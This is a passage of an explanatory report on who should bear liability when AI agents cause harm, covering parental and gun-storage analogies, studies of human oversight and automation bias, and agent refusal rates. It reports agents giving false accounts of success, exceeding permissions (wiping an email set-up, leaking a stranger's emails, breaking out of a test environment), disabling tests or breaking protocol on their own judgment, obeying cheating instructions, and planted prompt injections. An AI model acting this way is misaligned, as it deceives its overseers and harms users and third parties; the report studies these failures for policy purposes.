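| France | A child in their care causes harm, even if neither parent nor child was at fault | None |
| Germany | A child in their care causes harm, unless they prove that they supervised properly or that supervision would have made no difference | None |

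French courts made parents strictly liable for harm their children cause in 1997, after a 12-year-old on a bicycle collided with a moped. Good supervision is no defence. Parents can avoid liability only if something outside anyone's control caused the harm, and they can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. Most French families have home insurance that covers such claims, so the rule mainly guarantees that victims can collect. It gives parents little financial reason to supervise more closely.

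A German case from 2012 is closer to the problem of AI agents, because the harm took place online. A 13-year-old boy had shared music illegally, and several record companies sued his parents. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the parents had done enough by telling a normally obedient child that file sharing was illegal and forbidding it. They did not have to check his computer unless they had specific signs that he was disobeying.

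The owner of the invoice firm could similarly argue that the agent had behaved well and had been told to act lawfully. But while a German court can rely on common knowledge of how a 13-year-old will respond to clear instructions, nobody has comparable knowledge of how an agent will interpret an instruction when a debtor stops answering its emails.

### Whether liability reduces juvenile offending

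There is little good evidence on whether these laws make children behave better. Officials in Silverton, Oregon, attributed a sharp fall in juvenile crime to a 1995 ordinance that let them fine parents. But the town had only a few thousand residents, so a handful of teenagers moving away could have had the same effect. Comparing France with Germany would not help much, because they differ in policing, schools and much else besides their rules on parents.

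English courts have tried sending parents on courses instead of making them pay. Deborah Ghate and Marcelo Ramella evaluated these programmes for the Youth Justice Board in 2002. The share of young offenders with a conviction fell from 89% in the year before their parents took part to about 62% in the year after, and the average number of offences roughly halved. The evaluation had no comparison group, though, and courts tend to step in when a child's behaviour is at its worst, after which it often improves anyway.

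Even a well-designed study might find that liability makes little difference to how careful parents are. Most parents already want to keep their children out of trouble, for reasons much stronger than a $2,500 bill. Parents who have lost control of a teenager may not know what else to do, even if they are liable. The owner of the invoice firm has less at stake in the customer's welfare than a parent has in a child's. Liability could therefore have a larger effect on users of agents than on parents, provided that users know of a precaution worth taking.

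### Guns within a child's reach

Child-access prevention laws penalise adults who leave a gun where a child can get it. The research organisation RAND concluded in the 2024 edition of its review of American gun laws that these laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people. It rated the evidence "supportive", its highest rating.

A 1997 study by Peter Cummings and colleagues examined 12 states with laws requiring safe gun storage. Accidental shooting deaths among children under 15 were 23% lower than expected while the laws were in force. When Daniel Webster and Marc Starnes added more states and years, they found that Florida accounted for most of the benefit. Accidental shooting deaths fell by 51% there, with no clear change in the other states taken together. Florida's law was the first of its kind and was widely publicized, and violating it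 could be a felony.

Hooman Azad and colleagues (2020) compared laws on children's access to guns, using all 13,697 firearm deaths of American children under 15 from 1991 to 2016. Laws that punished careless gun storage were associated with 13% fewer deaths. Laws that applied only to adults who recklessly or knowingly gave a child a gun were not associated with fewer deaths.

That difference suggests that Pearson's proposal, which would make most users of AI liable only for recklessness, might leave ordinary carelessness unchanged. The comparison is far from exact, because the two kinds of gun law cover different acts and states that pass the tougher version may differ in other ways.

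Laws requiring adults to keep guns away from children are a much better model for deterrence than dog-bite statutes, but they aren't strict liability. They focus on a precaution that is cheap, easy to understand and effective. A basic gun lock costs less than a family meal. The penalties are mostly criminal, so an adult with no savings still has something to lose. Several of the laws also apply as soon as a child could reach the gun, even if no one has been hurt.

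An equivalent for agents would penalise users who leave dangerous tools within an agent's reach. A business might have to keep administrator passwords out of any system its agents can read, or set a spending limit on every agent with access to its bank account. Such a law would not stop an agent that found an unknown flaw and used it to get into a system without a password.

### What a keeper can change

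Pearson rejects both animals and children as analogies for AI. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and can recognise a violent one, whereas an elderly user may not realise that a chatbot is making things up. A mother with a difficult child can ask her parents or friends for advice, but nobody has generations of experience with language models. Pearson thinks treating users like the keepers of wild animals would be even worse, because ChatGPT looks much less threatening than a bear or a Komodo dragon, and its makers present it as easy to use.

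However, a wolf's keeper does not need to know that particular wolf to know the risk. Everyone knows that wolves are dangerous, and the law relies on that. Lawmakers could give users of agents similar notice by publishing a list of risky kinds of access. The owner of the invoice firm would not need to understand neural networks to read that an agent with passwords is classed as dangerous. Pearson also wrote that an AI model would not break out of a computer and attack the neighbour's toddler, "at least, not yet". OpenAI's agents did not physically attack anyone, but they did break out of their test environment and into Hugging Face.

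Pearson's point about knowledge still holds, but more narrowly. Users can learn from a list that some agents are dangerous, but not what their own agent is about to do. Dogs do harm in a few familiar ways, and they often growl first. But Yao observes that an agent's user may not have chosen the harmful path, and its developer may not have foreseen it. An update can also change an agent's behaviour overnight, while a gentle dog usually stays gentle from one day to the next. Strict liability can still lead such a user to run the agent less, but it is less likely to help them use it better.

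Lior objects for a different reason, that sorting AI into wild and domestic is arbitrary. People trained every AI system to perform some task, so all of them are in a sense domesticated, yet even a seemingly harmless one may be unpredictable. This is a good reason to classify agents by their access, which a court can check, instead of by their nature. Lior adds that the distinction hardly matters because both categories usually lead to strict liability, but this overlooks the free bite, which would excuse most of the break-ins in the example of the 10,000 firms.

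*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) criticizes the comparison between AI and children. Parents' responsibility fades as a child matures, and it ends when the child becomes an adult who can own property and answer for their own conduct. By Pearson's account, Scherer warns that treating AI the same way would lead to legal personhood for AI. Developers would eventually stop being responsible for systems they had shaped far more thoroughly than any parent shapes a child.

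When a parent's liability fades, the child becomes liable instead, but an agent has nothing to pay with. If a legislature reduced the user's liability as an agent built up a good record, the customer in the invoice case would lose $400,000 because the agent had previously behaved well. It would be better to reward a good record with cheaper insurance or fewer required checks, and to restart the record whenever the developer replaced the model.

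Scherer also calls strict liability too blunt for a technology as changeable as learning systems. But that changeability may favour strict liability, because a rule that requires a specific precaution goes out of date when agents change, while a user or developer who pays for every accident has a reason to keep looking for new precautions.

A developer can correct a fault in every hosted copy of an agent at once, but nobody can do that for dogs or children. If a family does not train its dog, nobody else will, so the law has little choice but to make the family pay. The evidence on dog owners and parents can therefore suggest how users would respond to liability, but not whether they are the right people to hold liable. The argument for user liability is strongest where only the person or firm held liable can take the precaution, such as locking a gun cabinet or protecting passwords.

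A fine may encourage precautions of that kind more than damages do. In the earlier example, the $600 login safeguard would save the invoice firm only $250 a year in expected damages, so the owner would not buy it. Now suppose the law also imposes a $4,000 fine for running a debt-collection agent without the safeguard, and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year. The expected fine is $400 a year, so the safeguard would save the firm $650 a year in expected damages and fines, more than its $600 cost. The firm could pay this fine in full, unlike a $400,000 judgment.

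Strict liability for dog owners is an old idea. Under the Charter of the Forest, which governed England's royal forests from 1217, people who kept dogs there had to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot, which made it harder for the dog to chase the king's deer. An owner whose dog still had its claws at inspection paid three shillings, even if the dog had never caught a deer.

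## Whether users can supervise their agents

Strict user liability gives users a reason to watch their AI agents. This incentive makes third parties safer only if users watch more and catch harmful actions in time to stop them.

### Paying for a second look

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, models a person who must choose between a safe course and a risky one. The safe course gains nothing. The risky course gains V, but with probability q conditions are bad and it does third parties harm H, which exceeds V. An AI system advises the person on whether conditions are good. With probability p the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise the advice is no better than a coin toss.

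The user can pay k to check favourable advice before acting on it. If the advice is unreliable, the check reveals this with probability m. A user who causes harm also suffers a reputational loss, d, regardless of who pays the damages. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but users cannot see whether it has done so.

A liable user makes the best choices for society, given how reliable the system is. If the system is very unreliable, the user ignores it and takes the safe course. If it is moderately reliable, the user checks favourable advice and acts only if the check finds nothing wrong. If it is highly reliable, the user acts without checking, because a check would catch too few errors to be worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, since users won't pay more for an improvement they can't see.

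A liable developer invests in reducing errors, because fewer errors mean lower damages. But when the developer is liable, users act on all favourable advice without checking it, unless they have a lot of reputation to lose.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with numbers that can be read as thousands of dollars. The risky course gains $4,000 but has a 30% chance of bad conditions, in which case it does $20,000 of harm and costs the user $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and exposes 80% of unreliable answers. The table shows the resulting chance of harm each time someone consults the system.

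| Reliability before the developer invests | Chance of harm if the user is liable | Chance of harm if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% (the user checks) | 5.5% (reliability rises to 63%, no checks) |
| 80% | 0.6% (the user checks) | 1.6% (reliability rises to 89%, no checks) |
| 90% | 1.5% (the user no longer checks) | 0.25% (reliability rises to 98%, no checks) |

With these numbers, user liability is safer than developer liability as long as it leads users to check the agent's work. Liable users stop checking once the agent is about 89% reliable, so a more reliable agent can cause more harm than a less reliable one. Above that level, developer liability is safer.

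De Chiara and colleagues rank the rules by the combined profits of user and developer after paying for all harm. On that measure, developer liability is already better at 80%, partly because checks cost money and lead users to pass up some good opportunities. They conclude that user liability can be the better rule only if it prompts users to check, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

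The result also depends on users being able to pay. The invoice firm could pay only an eighth of its customer's loss. A user who could pay only that share of the $20,000 would never pay to check favourable advice.

### What reputation adds

Reputation can partly replace liability. An architect whose building fails may lose clients even if a software company pays for the repairs. But in the example, a user who owed no damages would start checking only if the reputational loss exceeded about $14,000, more than three times the gain from the risky course. The owner of the invoice firm would lose the customer whose records the agent destroyed, but other customers might never hear about it.

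A stronger reputational motive can also backfire by making users too cautious to act on the system's advice, which leaves a liable developer with no reason to improve it. Developers may also invest less when users get better at checking, because they expect users to catch more errors and so expect to owe less in damages.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes users liable only if they fail to check, and the developer liable otherwise. Under this rule, users check too often, just to shift liability to the developer. If a court can verify that users checked but not what they found, those with little reputation at stake follow the advice even after finding it unreliable. Platforms that collect approvals as evidence have the same weakness.

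The model describes advice that a person then acts on, so it fits an agent that presents a plan and waits for a response much better than one that works overnight unsupervised.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Users in the Barcelona model know the odds and pay attention, but real users are prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In the model in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, users must sometimes step in, but inattention makes their interventions less effective and raises the expected harm.

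Most of the relevant experiments vary accountability rather than legal liability. Accountable participants expect to answer for their performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task with help from an automated aid. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Wilkins's thesis on the subject cites a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which accountability also improved performance.

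Accountability had less effect on experienced professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 93 people used a computerised dashboard to assess job applicants. Participants who learned that the system could make errors verified its scores more thoroughly, but those who learned only that they were responsible for the decision did not. If users of agents respond the same way, a statute that makes them liable may do less to improve their supervision than a clear warning about what agents get wrong.

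Supervision also depends on how much effort users make. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts made less effort when the AI was confident.

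Users who face real liability may supervise their agents better than the participants in these experiments did. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies of automation bias and finds that many tested online workers who had no stake in the tasks and earned more by finishing quickly. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Liability would give the owner of the invoice firm an incentive to check the agent's work, but it would not make the owner an expert.

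### Approving almost everything

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read plans much more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

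Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

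The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a liable owner would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because users get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less. However, the decline over a session fits Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they are worst at.

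A detection rate this low would reverse most of the results in the table above. If a check exposed 13.6% of unreliable answers instead of 80%, a liable user would check only when the system's reliability was between about 36% and 46%. At 80% reliability, the user would act without checking, and the chance of harm would be 3%, compared with 1.6% under developer liability. User liability would still prevent harm from the worst systems, because below about 36% reliability the user would refuse to act on the advice.

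Users can supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That may be sensible, though most of them are programmers, who can recognise trouble in code.

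Humans also supervised agents less on complex tasks, where supervision is harder. When other companies' agents ran on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Most of this activity was low-risk, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. However, emails to customers count as irreversible, and sending them is the invoice agent's whole job.

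The automatic check is now the default for most individual users of Claude Code. Anthropic designs the check, but users can switch it off. Many had already switched off the permission requests it replaced, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed them. User liability would give people a reason to leave the check on, but it would do less to make Anthropic look for the 11% of dangerous commands that the check missed.

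### Failures that owners did not see

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in early 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the free software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Each had an email account, a chat account and broad control of its own virtual machine. Each also had an owner, but other people could write to it.

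One agent agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. That person then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so with that person's approval it wiped its whole email set-up. The owner found out afterwards and had to reinstall the set-up. The agent claimed that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

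In another case, two agents told to respond to each other kept up a conversation for at least nine days. Agents also responded to simple requests to monitor a file by starting background programs with no end point, then reported success. In a third case, two agents agreed to remember everything a stranger sent them. Ten large emails overwhelmed the mail server, and neither agent had warned its owner.

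The owners were AI researchers who knew that colleagues were testing their agents, so they were better prepared than most users. They still lacked accurate information. Reading an agent's summary is the easiest way to supervise it, but this fails when the agent reports something that did not happen. The owner of the invoice firm could read every weekly report and learn only that the agent was "following up with customers".

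An owner who noticed a problem could sometimes end it at once. A researcher had pressed one agent for over an hour to leave its chat server when the owner told the agent that the server was the agent's own and it could stay, and the agent complied immediately.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to measure how often they happen. The damage fell mostly on the agents' owners, but some of it reached outsiders. At a stranger's request, one agent disclosed the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the stranger. The people who wrote those emails could not have supervised the agent.

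### When several agents share a task

A user who cannot watch an agent might set other agents to watch it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of agents is as careful as one. In the main task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals at once, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

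In some runs, a single agent did the whole task, while in others, one agent acted as manager and divided the work among eight more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The researchers had another AI model read the agents' logs. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in safety. Each agent did its own part, but none was responsible for the safety of the whole. Teams were also less safe on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but these behaviours explained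 that gap less well.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

User liability could encourage firms to organise their agents this way, since it takes little effort once someone knows to do it. But many users do not design their teams of agents. An agent may set up its own helpers, and the owner of the invoice firm might not know that there was more than one agent. In that case only the platform or developer can name a safety lead. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

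### Precautions that need no watching

Many of the useful steps a user can take come before the agent starts. Shapira and colleagues, for example, kept their agents on separate machines so that an owner could grant read-only access to a calendar without exposing everything on a personal computer.

| Precaution | What it can prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent that can only read the accounts and send email cannot log in to a customer's system | It can still email a forged court order |
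| Spending limits | Large payments that nobody approved | The agent may promise to pay later, as in the Davos sponsorship |
| Backups | Permanent loss of records the user holds | They do not restore a stranger's records |
| Test runs | Failures that happen often | A hundred trial jobs have a 1% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 10,000 |
| Not delegating the task | Any harm the agent would have done | The user also gives up the benefit |

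These measures cost little compared with constant attention. Suppose the invoice agent asks for permission 5,000 times a year, and the owner spends 30 seconds on each request. That takes about 42 hours, or $1,250 if the owner's time is worth $30 an hour. If the owner caught dangerous actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, reviewing the requests would reduce the $4,000 of expected annual harm in the earlier example by only $544. The owner, who has only $50,000 to lose, would save $68 in expected damages.

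Suppose the owner spends an hour removing permissions the agent does not need, and this halves the risk. The hour costs $30 and prevents $2,000 of expected harm a year. Even an owner who could pay only an eighth of the loss would save $250 in expected damages, and so has a reason to do it. Like locking up a gun, removing permissions is a precaution taken once that keeps working after the owner stops paying attention.

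Permissions need some upkeep. A sandbox is an isolated space where an agent cannot reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach as safe but demanding, because the user must configure each new capability. Tasks that need the internet also break the isolation. Users are tempted to grant broad access once and forget about it, and liability would discourage that.

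User liability is therefore most likely to reduce harm that comes from unnecessary access, missing limits, or tasks that were barely worth delegating. It is much less likely to reduce harm from an agent that misuses access it needs, acts within seconds, or reports that all is well. For example, the owner of an invoice agent that must log in to customers' payment portals can't remove that permission without ending the task.

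### The nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when a person takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light indicated only that it had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, and much of the blame fell on them. The owner of the invoice firm would be in a similar position after reading an agent's false report of success.

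Laws that require human oversight can create crumple zones too. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Ben Green's argument that such policies for government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps. A person signs off on decisions they cannot really assess and can then be blamed for them. Unlike strict user liability, some branches of law avoid this by making liability depend on what the defendant could control. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that in American copyright law, someone is vicariously liable for another's infringement only if they had the "right and ability to supervise" it.

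Supporters of strict liability can reply that holding users liable even when they can't supervise their agents is an advantage. If nobody can supervise an agent on a task, the safest choice may be not to give it the task, and a user who will pay for every accident has a reason to make that choice. A rule that excused users whenever supervision was impossible would make the least controllable agents the cheapest to use. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not decide whether the plant should exist, the owner of the invoice firm can stop using the agent and go back to writing letters.

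The reply is sound for users who know that they cannot supervise the agent and who have enough to lose. It is weaker for a small firm that believes a platform's assurance that its agent asks for approval before doing anything important. The firm's owner will delegate the task, approve the agent's requests and learn of the problem only when the firm is sued. Other users might learn from the firm's bankruptcy, but the agent would still have the same flaw.

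The objection is also weaker when the user is a large company. The person overseeing the agent is often a junior employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day, but strict user liability falls on the employer, who decided how many requests one person should review. A statute could keep the liability with the employer by barring it from recovering the damages from that employee.

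## Whether agents would refuse harmful instructions

An AI agent that refuses to break into a stranger's computer protects the stranger even when nobody is supervising it. Whether developers build such agents depends partly on who pays for the harm when an agent complies. It also depends on whether the harmful step came from the user or from somewhere else, because only users who don't intend the harm would want the agent to refuse.

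### Who gains from a refusal

In the invoice case, the owner asked only for payment, and the agent chose the break-in. Many instructions leave the method open like this. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which ways of making money are off limits. Mukherjee and Chang imagine an agent that is told to produce a report on market trends and sets up a swarm of smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material.

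The owner could also have ordered the same break-in outright, or an outsider could have hidden a message in an email the agent read, telling it to log in to the customer's system and delete everything. Security researchers call such a hidden message a prompt injection. In that case, refusing means ignoring the message and carrying on with the owner's task.

The customer gains from a refusal every time. The table shows who else does.

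| Where the harm comes from | If the user is liable | If the developer is liable | If the platform is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants it | Neither the user, who wants the agent to comply, nor the developer, who would lose a customer | The developer, who avoids paying damages | The platform, which avoids paying damages |
| The user has a lawful goal, and the agent picks a harmful method | The user, up to the amount they can pay; the developer only if users pay more for safer agents | The developer; the user mostly wants the task finished | The platform; the developer only if platforms prefer safer models |
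| An outsider plants instructions | The user, whose own data may also be at risk | The developer, and the user if their own data is at risk | The platform, and the user if their own data is at risk |

An honest owner who is liable wants an agent that refuses harmful instructions, at least until the expected loss exceeds what the firm can pay. Liability matters less for instructions planted by outsiders. An outsider who can turn an agent against a customer can often turn it against its user too, for example by having it forward the firm's bank details, so users would want protection under any liability rule.

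A dishonest owner wants an agent that will carry out harmful instructions. Suppose a break-in would bring a firm $30,000 that it could not otherwise collect and do $400,000 of damage, and the victim has a one in ten chance of tracing it. If the firm has only $50,000 to lose, it expects to pay $5,000 and come out $25,000 ahead, so it would drop any agent that refused. If the developer owes nothing for the damage, an agent that refused would cost it the firm's subscription, perhaps $2,000 a year, and save it nothing. If the developer is liable, an agent that complied would cost it an expected $40,000. User liability would be enough to deter a firm that could pay in full, but people who plan frauds tend to be hard to find and to keep their money out of reach.

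Strict user liability is more likely to produce agents that ask for permission than agents that refuse harmful instructions. Honest users would want agents that don't break into computers on their own initiative. Training agents not to do this might also make them refuse orders to do it, which would protect the victims of dishonest users. But honest users only need an agent that asks before it acts, for example before logging in to a customer's system, so that they can say no. A dishonest user could approve the action, so developers can sell the same agent to both.

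A liable platform would put more pressure on developers than a one-person firm could, because the platform chooses a model for thousands of customers and can test several before signing a contract.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Many people fall between these two owners in honesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten rolls of a die. Participants earned one cent per spot they reported, so always claiming a six would earn them 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest gave the job to a simple computer program.

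| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results among those who delegated. People cheated most when they could get a false report without explicitly asking for one.

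An order to recover unpaid invoices is more like the dial in the die-rolling experiment than like a list of rules. Some owners who would never order a break-in may prefer not to know how the money was recovered. Strict user liability works well for these owners because they owe the same amount however vague their instructions were. A rule that charged users less for harm they had not ordered would reward vagueness. Mukherjee and Chang describe such a rule in Roman law, where slaves could do business with a fund their master had given them. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but liable only up to the value of the fund for other transactions the slave made in managing it. Participants in the die-rolling experiment faced no penalty for cheating, so it does not show how far liability would have changed their choices.

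Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. People asked the AI agents for no more cheating on the die rolls than they asked of the humans. In this experiment and a similar one about taxes, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. But four AI models carried out about 95% of such instructions on the die rolls and 60% on the taxes, where cheating took money from the Red Cross.

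Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. But the comparison with people still matters, because existing liability rules have been able to rely on people refusing some harmful instructions. A dishonest owner used to need a bookkeeper willing to forge a court order, and many bookkeepers would have refused.

The researchers also tested three kinds of message to discourage cheating. One was a general reminder about fairness, one said that misreporting a die roll was dishonest, and one prohibited it. They placed each message either in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. On the die rolls, it was the only version that stopped the three newer models from cheating most of the time.

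Such a ban has to name the particular kind of cheating, so someone must anticipate it. A user who wants to cheat will not add the ban. A platform could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but has little financial reason to if only the user pays for the harm.

### How often agents refused in 2026

AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure whether agents refuse harmful tasks. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) describes it as covering 44 basic harmful behaviours in eight categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Results from newer evaluations are mixed and depend on where the harm comes from.

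Recent models refuse most openly malicious requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, refused 88% of malicious computer tasks without extra safeguards, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 78%, according to CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding and computer requests about as often as other recent Claude models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when asked to do things like commit fraud.

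A model that refuses 88% of requests still complies with about one in nine, and a fraudster can try again. If each attempt were independent, the fraudster would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. But a model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again unless the fraudster rewords it.

Hacking was a large exception in the middle of the year. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), six models refused 5% or less of offensive cybersecurity tasks, and three of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of these tasks, but only 13% of a harder set in which the task was to scout a system and plan a security assessment instead of testing for weaknesses. Security professionals do this work lawfully every day, so a model that always refused would be useless to them, but the invoice break-in would begin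 with the same steps.

Agents refuse less reliably when a harmful method looks harmless to them. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) tested whether models would cut corners when a teammate pressed them to. The most advanced models passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting such pressure and reporting misconduct. Open models passed 75% of the tests on resisting pressure. Some failures occurred when the teammate took the forbidden step and asked the model only to approve it. Three times, Claude Opus approved switching off a faulty software test, although its instructions prohibited any change to the tests. It refused every time when switching off a check could hurt someone, such as a check that protected people with a sesame allergy.

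In a simulated resuscitation, a surgeon asked three leading models to shock a patient who had a guide wire in a vein. The models refused, but in 89% of their runs they then ordered the wire pulled out so that they could give the shock, which the team's protocol also prohibited. Two of the models did this even when nobody was pressing them. All three models broke the rule because they had judged for themselves that doing so would do no harm, not because they were ordered to. An agent might log in to a debtor's computer for the same reason.

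The software around a model also affects whether an agent refuses. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examined harm that can follow from innocent instructions. It counted a task as attempted if the agent went ahead without refusing in at least one of three runs. The open-source models attempted every task, and Claude models attempted substantially fewer. But agent frameworks, which connect a model to tools and direct its steps, generally attempted about 95% or more, however well the developer had trained the underlying model to be safe. If a platform's framework weakens a model's refusals, making only the model's developer liable puts the loss on the wrong company.

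Developers report clear progress against planted instructions. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the AI security company Gray Swan. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks much better than its predecessor and is less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. Paying customers want both improvements, so developers had a reason to make them even without strict liability.

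### What already makes companies refuse

Developers also train models to refuse openly malicious requests, even though they are not strictly liable for misuse. Part of the reason is company policy. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. Anthropic said it placed blocks on its Fable 5 model because the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could give criminals serious help they could not get from a search engine. Companies that sell to banks and hospitals also have reputations to protect, and developers can still be sued for ordinary negligence.

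Regulators add pressure, but not consistently. The FTC, for example, penalised Rytr and later set the order aside.

These motives are strongest for harms that would make the news. A developer that fears headlines about bioweapons may care much less about forged payment demands, and a little-known developer may not care about headlines at all. Liability for damages would also cover small losses, if victims found it worthwhile to sue.

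### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers build agents that refuse to break the law even for the people they work for. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their user's interests, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. They think developers don't need to program a fixed list of legal rules into the agents, as earlier scholars imagined, because current models can read statutes and cases themselves.

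The proposal concentrates on central parts of criminal and constitutional law and on basic tort law. It does not require agents to obey every regulation perfectly, and it might let them take some legal risks. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about applying it to agents that do government work, and are unsure when the law should require private agents to meet its requirements.

One difficulty is that laws bind only persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) points out that telling an AI to follow the law is at present like telling a cow to follow it. The suggested remedy is for legislatures to give agents legal duties without rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal basis for this and its technical feasibility. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a three-day workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for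 Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their discussions without claiming a consensus.

Strict user liability alone would favor henchmen over law-following agents. An agent trained to protect its user from lawsuits would have a reason to avoid break-ins, but it could protect the user just as well by leaving no evidence. If the chance of a victim tracing a break-in to the user fell from 100% to 10%, the user would save as much, on average, as if break-ins became ten times rarer. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that henchmen might hide their crimes from their users, who could then deny knowing anything. Under strict liability, ignorance would be no defense in a civil suit, but the victim would still have to identify the user.

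Some customers would choose agents that are willing to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues call every built-in legal constraint "a tax on the principal's goals" and expect healthy demand for agents without such constraints. Köbis and colleagues found some evidence of this demand. Participants who saw agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

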